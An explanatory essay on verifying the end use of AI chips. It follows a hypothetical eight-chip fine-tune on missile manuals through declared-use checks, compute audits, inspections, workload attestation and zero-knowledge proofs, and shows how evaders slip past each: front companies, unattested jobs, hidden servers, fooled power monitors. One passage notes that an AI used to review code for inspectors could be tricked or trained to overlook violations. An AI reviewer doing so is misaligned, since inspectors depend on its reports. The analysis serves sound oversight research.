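Location checks might also change where small runs take place. If smuggling eight chips became risky enough, a laboratory in Shenzhen might rent eight in Malaysia instead. The location result would no longer look suspicious, although the run was the same. But a commercial data centre would hold the customer's contract, payments and usage records, and an investigator would have a far better chance of getting those than of inspecting a military laboratory in China.

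## Adding checks that bear on the workload

Suppose the port-logistics company uses eight of the 64 chips it rents in Singapore to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter language model on missile manuals for a military customer. By the earlier estimate, the run takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 3.7 hours on eight H100s, and the location records contain nothing unusual. To learn about the run, a checker would need evidence from the customer's records, the provider's logs, the people involved or the computation itself. The table lists four ways to get such evidence, roughly from least to most intrusive.

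| Check | Who does it | What it observes | Maturity | Main weakness | Would it reveal the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Seller, cloud provider or outside auditor | The customer's declaration and public records | Partly in use | A front company with a plausible business | No |
| Auditing the computing each customer receives | Cloud provider, reporting to an auditor or BIS | Chips, hours and utilisation | New, but uses ordinary billing data | Small jobs disappear in the total | No |
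| Inspecting records and interviewing staff | BIS, auditors or international inspectors | Job logs, code, data and what people know | Long used in arms control, hardly tried on AI workloads | Limited samples, deleted files, loyal staff | Possibly, if inspectors examined the right job or person |
| Workload attestation | The hardware signs a record and a remote checker verifies it | Fingerprints of the program, data and finished model | Research prototypes | The holder can run the job without it | Only if every job needed it and someone could examine the data |

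### Comparing declared use with the customer's business

Avellar and Grunewald propose that customers declare their line of business, the workloads they intend to run and the regions where they will run them. An auditor would compare the declaration with business registrations, annual reports and financial statements. Auditors with local expertise would be best, because official records are hard to get in some countries and customers can falsify the copies they supply. No official accreditation for such auditors exists yet.

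This check is good at finding crude mismatches, such as a furniture wholesaler that orders 500 H100s. But the logistics company would pass easily, because it is a real company that analyses satellite photographs and could truthfully declare that it also fine-tunes language models to search documents.

Avellar and Grunewald expect the check to fail against anyone sophisticated enough to set up or buy a company whose business would justify heavy computing. They therefore recommend it mainly for places with a low risk of diversion, or alongside other checks. It is still worth doing because it is cheap and some dishonest customers are careless.

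### Auditing the computing each customer receives

For a compute provisioning audit, the cloud provider gathers its billing records and the logs that show which chips each customer used. For each job, it then multiplies peak speed, utilisation, active seconds and number of chips, as in the first section. For the conversion run, this gives:

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 13,300 × 8 ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A provider that can't measure utilisation could assume a standard figure or estimate utilisation from power use. It would add up each customer's jobs, check the total against the chip-hours it billed, and report to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an auditor twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "medium" for effectiveness.

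The audit would measure the conversion run correctly, but nobody reading the report could tell that the run had happened. If the logistics company kept all 64 chips busy for six months at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP in total, and the conversion run would account for one part in 9,500 of that. Changing the assumed utilisation from 40 to 41 per cent would alter the total by more than 200 times the compute used in the run.

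These audits are better suited to enforcing a cap on how much computing certain customers may buy. A customer could evade such a cap by renting from several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. A customer planning a 3.7-hour run wouldn't need to split it among providers.

### Why size thresholds miss small jobs

To limit the burden, Avellar and Grunewald would apply both checks only to customers above some level of computing, but they admit that some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptional amounts of it. They conclude that end-use verification should be one layer of enforcement, not the main safeguard against the most determined adversaries.

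The conversion run is a serious problem for any threshold based on size because it uses only about 30 chip-hours, which would cost $90 at the earlier assumed price of $3 an hour. A threshold low enough to include it would also include many students, hospitals and small companies, and the reports would still give only the size of their jobs. A threshold of 10,000 chip-hours a quarter would exclude most of them, but a customer could do more than 300 conversion runs a quarter without reaching it.

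Proposed international agreements set far higher thresholds. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The conversion run uses about 1/240 of the lower figure and eight chips, half the number that the draft would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence and deliberately leaves smaller work alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly limits its proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

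A rule can also depend on something other than size. One agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however little computing they take. That would cover some conversion runs in principle, but if a developer didn't apply for a licence, someone would still have to find out about the modification. For export controls, it may be more practical to choose customers for closer inspection based on their owners, their payments, a tip from an employee or a missing chip.

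### Inspecting records and interviewing staff

Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips could also ask what the chips have been doing. In Singapore, the data centre's logs might show that the logistics company used eight chips for 3.7 hours. The manuals and training code would belong to the company, which might have deleted its copies from the rack. The inspectors would then have to visit the company's office or examine its other computers.

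An American inspector can't enter that office at will. Avellar and Grunewald warn that following chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires access to company records and perhaps visits abroad. International agreements can provide stronger inspection rights. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of any facility in a member country at short notice, with no right of refusal. But no member has ever used this power, so it is uncertain how well it would work in a serious dispute.

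Even with full access, inspectors could miss a small job. If the rack did only runs of this size, it could complete about 1,550 in a month. An inspector who examined 50 at random would have a 3 per cent chance of picking the one conversion run.

Scher suggests using AI to review all the code, experiment logs and research documents at high-risk organisations. The AI could report only possible violations, so human inspectors would not have to read everything. This could solve much of the sampling problem, since today's models can read far more than a team of inspectors can. But inspectors would need to confirm that the review covered every job, and that nobody had tricked the model or trained it to overlook violations. A company could also leave the manuals out of the files it submitted.

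Interviews can provide evidence that the files don't contain. People had to collect the missile manuals, prepare them for training and judge whether the finished model gave useful answers, and they may know who ordered the work and why. Interviews are therefore the only one of the four checks that can provide direct evidence of the work's purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by giving inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility.

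Baker and colleagues say interviews and whistleblower programmes are relatively simple to set up, but that their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A project with hundreds of engineers is likely to include someone willing to talk, but a conversion run might involve only two or three people. Rewards could make people more willing to come forward. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

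Inspectors could also leave a current probe on the rack between visits. In the tests described earlier, Kimpson detected hidden training within seconds by comparing a chip's current with recordings of its declared activity, which was either serving a model or sitting idle. The logistics company openly trains models, so its recordings would have to include training, and the current during the conversion run might look much like the current during declared training.

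An inspector can test such a monitor by running a job known to be training and checking that the monitor flags it. This test exposes some faults but can miss others. In one of Kimpson's experiments, a monitor with incomplete reference recordings failed the test, flagging only 0.17 per cent of the known training. But when training had corrupted the recordings that set the alarm threshold, as in the case described earlier, the monitor passed by flagging more than 99 per cent of ordinary training, yet it missed training that ran alongside declared work.

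### Attesting the computation

Workload attestation goes beyond a chip's identity and firmware to cover the program, its data and the finished model. The most relevant prototype comes from Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, who combined an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100. Both have secure enclaves, which are protected areas that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. For a fine-tuning job, the method works like this:

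1. The server starts a protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer inside the enclave, and the processor measures the software in it.
2. The H100 signs a report on its own configuration, to prove that it is genuine and in protected mode.
3. As the training program reads each example, the software adds it to a running fingerprint of the data. The fingerprint comes out the same whatever order the program reads the examples in.
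4. When training ends, the software fingerprints the finished model, and the processor signs a record covering all the measurements.

The signed record is evidence that a particular program used particular data to produce a particular model. If the company later showed an inspector a folder of harmless shipping documents, the inspector could calculate the folder's fingerprint and check whether it matched the one in the record.

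The measurements add little time. When Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters on some 52,000 examples, the measurements added between 0.1 and 2.3 per cent to the total time, compared with the same work in the same protected environment without them. The largest model took 262 minutes instead of 258. Training a much smaller model from scratch had an overhead of up to 5.6 per cent.

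*EnclaveX* (2026) reports a similarly small overhead for the signed evidence. Checking a processor and an H200 together took about 1.18 seconds, and the system added about 1.3 per cent to the time taken by the manufacturers' own attestation. Neither overhead would matter much for a run lasting several hours.

The 70-billion-parameter run is larger than anything Chantasantitam and colleagues tested. At two bytes per parameter, the model alone takes 140 gigabytes of memory, and their single H100 had 94. Compressing the model could make it fit, but a run across eight chips would need a way to combine evidence from all of them, and the researchers leave proofs of distributed training to future work. Newer hardware may help. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that also encrypt the links between chips, so the protection can cover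 a whole server.

That hardware's standard attestation covers the software loaded at launch, but an attacker might still change what a program does while it runs. *WarpGuard* (2026) addresses this by recording which parts of its code a program on the chip executes. Recording every block of code made one benchmark take 9.3 times as long. Recording only the functions it called reduced this to 1.3 times. The tests on AI programs used already trained models for tasks such as classifying images, so the slowdown for fine-tuning is still uncertain.

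A bigger problem is that the holder decides which jobs to attest. The logistics company could attest its ship-counting runs and do the missile run on the same chips outside the protected environment. To rule this out, a checker would have to account for all the chips' time, or the hardware would have to block unattested work. Scher's list of possible measures includes restricting chips to approved models, which would be much more intrusive than letting a company prove something when it wants to.

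As in the earlier example of the photographs, the checker can't learn from the fingerprint what the data are about. Chantasantitam and colleagues' method can also attest statistics about a dataset without revealing the data. In principle, someone could write a program that runs inside the enclave, counts the documents about weapons and reports the total. But the program would have to recognise disguised documents and distinguish an arms-control researcher's use of a missile manual from a missile crew's use of the same manual.

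Finally, the prototype assumes that nobody physically tampers with the hardware. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital that rents chips from a large cloud company, but less so for a government that owns the chips and wants to cheat. Scher and Thiergart likewise doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. A checker would therefore need to know where the chips are, and probably guard them, before trusting their attestations.

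Zero-knowledge proofs, which don't rely on the chip, let someone prove mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. But they are slow to generate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, the 3.7-hour run would take about five months to prove on the same chips. The proof would be quick to check, but it wouldn't reveal the missile manuals unless the checker had demanded a proof about their contents.

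### Attempts to make use visible

Some companies and governments are already promising to verify more than location. In February 2026, the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 announced plans to build an assurance framework for its American AI chips. The National (2026) reported that G42 already had approval to buy advanced Nvidia chips. The framework would continuously verify where the chips are, who physically controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 also plans to track computing use cryptographically, with what it calls "token-level tracking".

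The announcement describes plans, not test results, and doesn't explain what this tracking would record. If the tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, counting them would show how much work the chips did but not its purpose. The secure environment planned for the chips may be more useful. G42 developed it with the American and Emirati governments, and it includes staff screening, access controls and continuous logs. An engineer planning a conversion run there would first need authorisation, and the logs could help an investigator later. But G42 would be monitoring its own customers, so the results would be more convincing if outside inspectors could examine the logs.

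G42 hopes that other members of Pax Silica will copy the framework. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes Pax Silica as the State Department's main economic security initiative, which the UAE joined in January 2026. The embassy presents such commitments as reassurance for American regulators about how the UAE uses the technology. Countries also have a commercial motive to offer this reassurance, since it may make chips easier to get. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that G42's cloud company, Core42, welcomed the decision in July on security grounds.

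In November, officials from ten countries, including the United States, the UAE and Singapore, signed the San Francisco Declaration. It seeks to strengthen efforts against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Addressing misuse goes beyond checking where chips are, but the signatories would still need a way to detect it.

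### Why checks still start with location

All these checks start with a known chip, so if the logistics company had a second, unregistered server in a warehouse, it could do the conversion run there and pass every check on the Singapore rack. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency initially relied on routine inspections of facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider a much broader range of information about each country.

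This is why proposals to verify international AI agreements usually begin by accounting for chips. Scher and Thiergart would first locate computing power, then try to verify that known chips are not doing a large training run. They would track chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips. Hidden sites can be hard to find, and developers can spread a training run over several of them. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if inspectors can't find hidden facilities, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

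The argument is strong for large training runs. In a method called compute accounting, a data centre's operator declares what its chips have done, and inspectors confirm some of the declarations, for instance by repeating part of the work. The operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 700,000 H100-hours. The site in the earlier example, with 10,000 H100s, has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so explaining just over 90 per cent of them would rule out such a run there within the month. But if the operator had another 10,000 chips elsewhere, the calculation would prove very little about its activities as a whole.

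For a small conversion run, the same method fails even at the declared site. To exclude a 30-chip-hour job, the data centre's operator would have to account for all but one part in 240,000 of its chip-hours. Inspectors also could not rule out small hidden sites. Scher calls a cluster of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable", because no known method could reliably find every such cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that even 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container with cooling equipment like that of many ordinary buildings.

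So location is a necessary base for verifying limits on large projects, but an incomplete one for verifying that nobody does small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips from the factory remains workable even when a violation needs only a few, although stealing that many would be easier. Coverage could improve with time, as older, untracked chips wear out and a registry includes more of those still working.

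### The cost of looking more closely

A location check reveals roughly where a chip is, while checks on the workload could reveal a company's customers, training code, data and models, which may be the most valuable things it has. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation, and concentrate power in the hands of the verifiers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) adds that governments could use hardware monitoring to spy on people who use chips legitimately. It lists classifying and verifying workloads as unsolved technical problems.

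One way to limit the harm is to monitor fewer people. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is easier and more desirable to focus on the few companies that build the most advanced models than on the many start-ups and academics who also use AI chips. This is sensible for the dangers it considers, but it would exempt almost everyone capable of a conversion run. Including them would mean examining an enormous number of innocent jobs in search of a $90 training run. A hospital in Singapore, for example, might reasonably object to American inspectors reading its patients' records.

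Secure enclaves can reduce this conflict but not remove it. They let a customer prove something about a job while keeping its data secret from the data centre's owner, but that secrecy would also stop the owner from noticing a folder of missile manuals. A program inside the enclave could read the files and report only whether they broke a rule, much as Scher suggests for code. Customers would then have to trust whoever wrote the program, and a government could later have it search for something else, such as criticism of its policies.

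Companies might accept more intrusion if they got something in return. Baker and colleagues suggest reliable checks on use could replace some blanket export bans, which would let chip makers sell to more customers. O'Gara and colleagues think governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls, but that good monitoring could at least make governments less likely to extend those controls to more countries.
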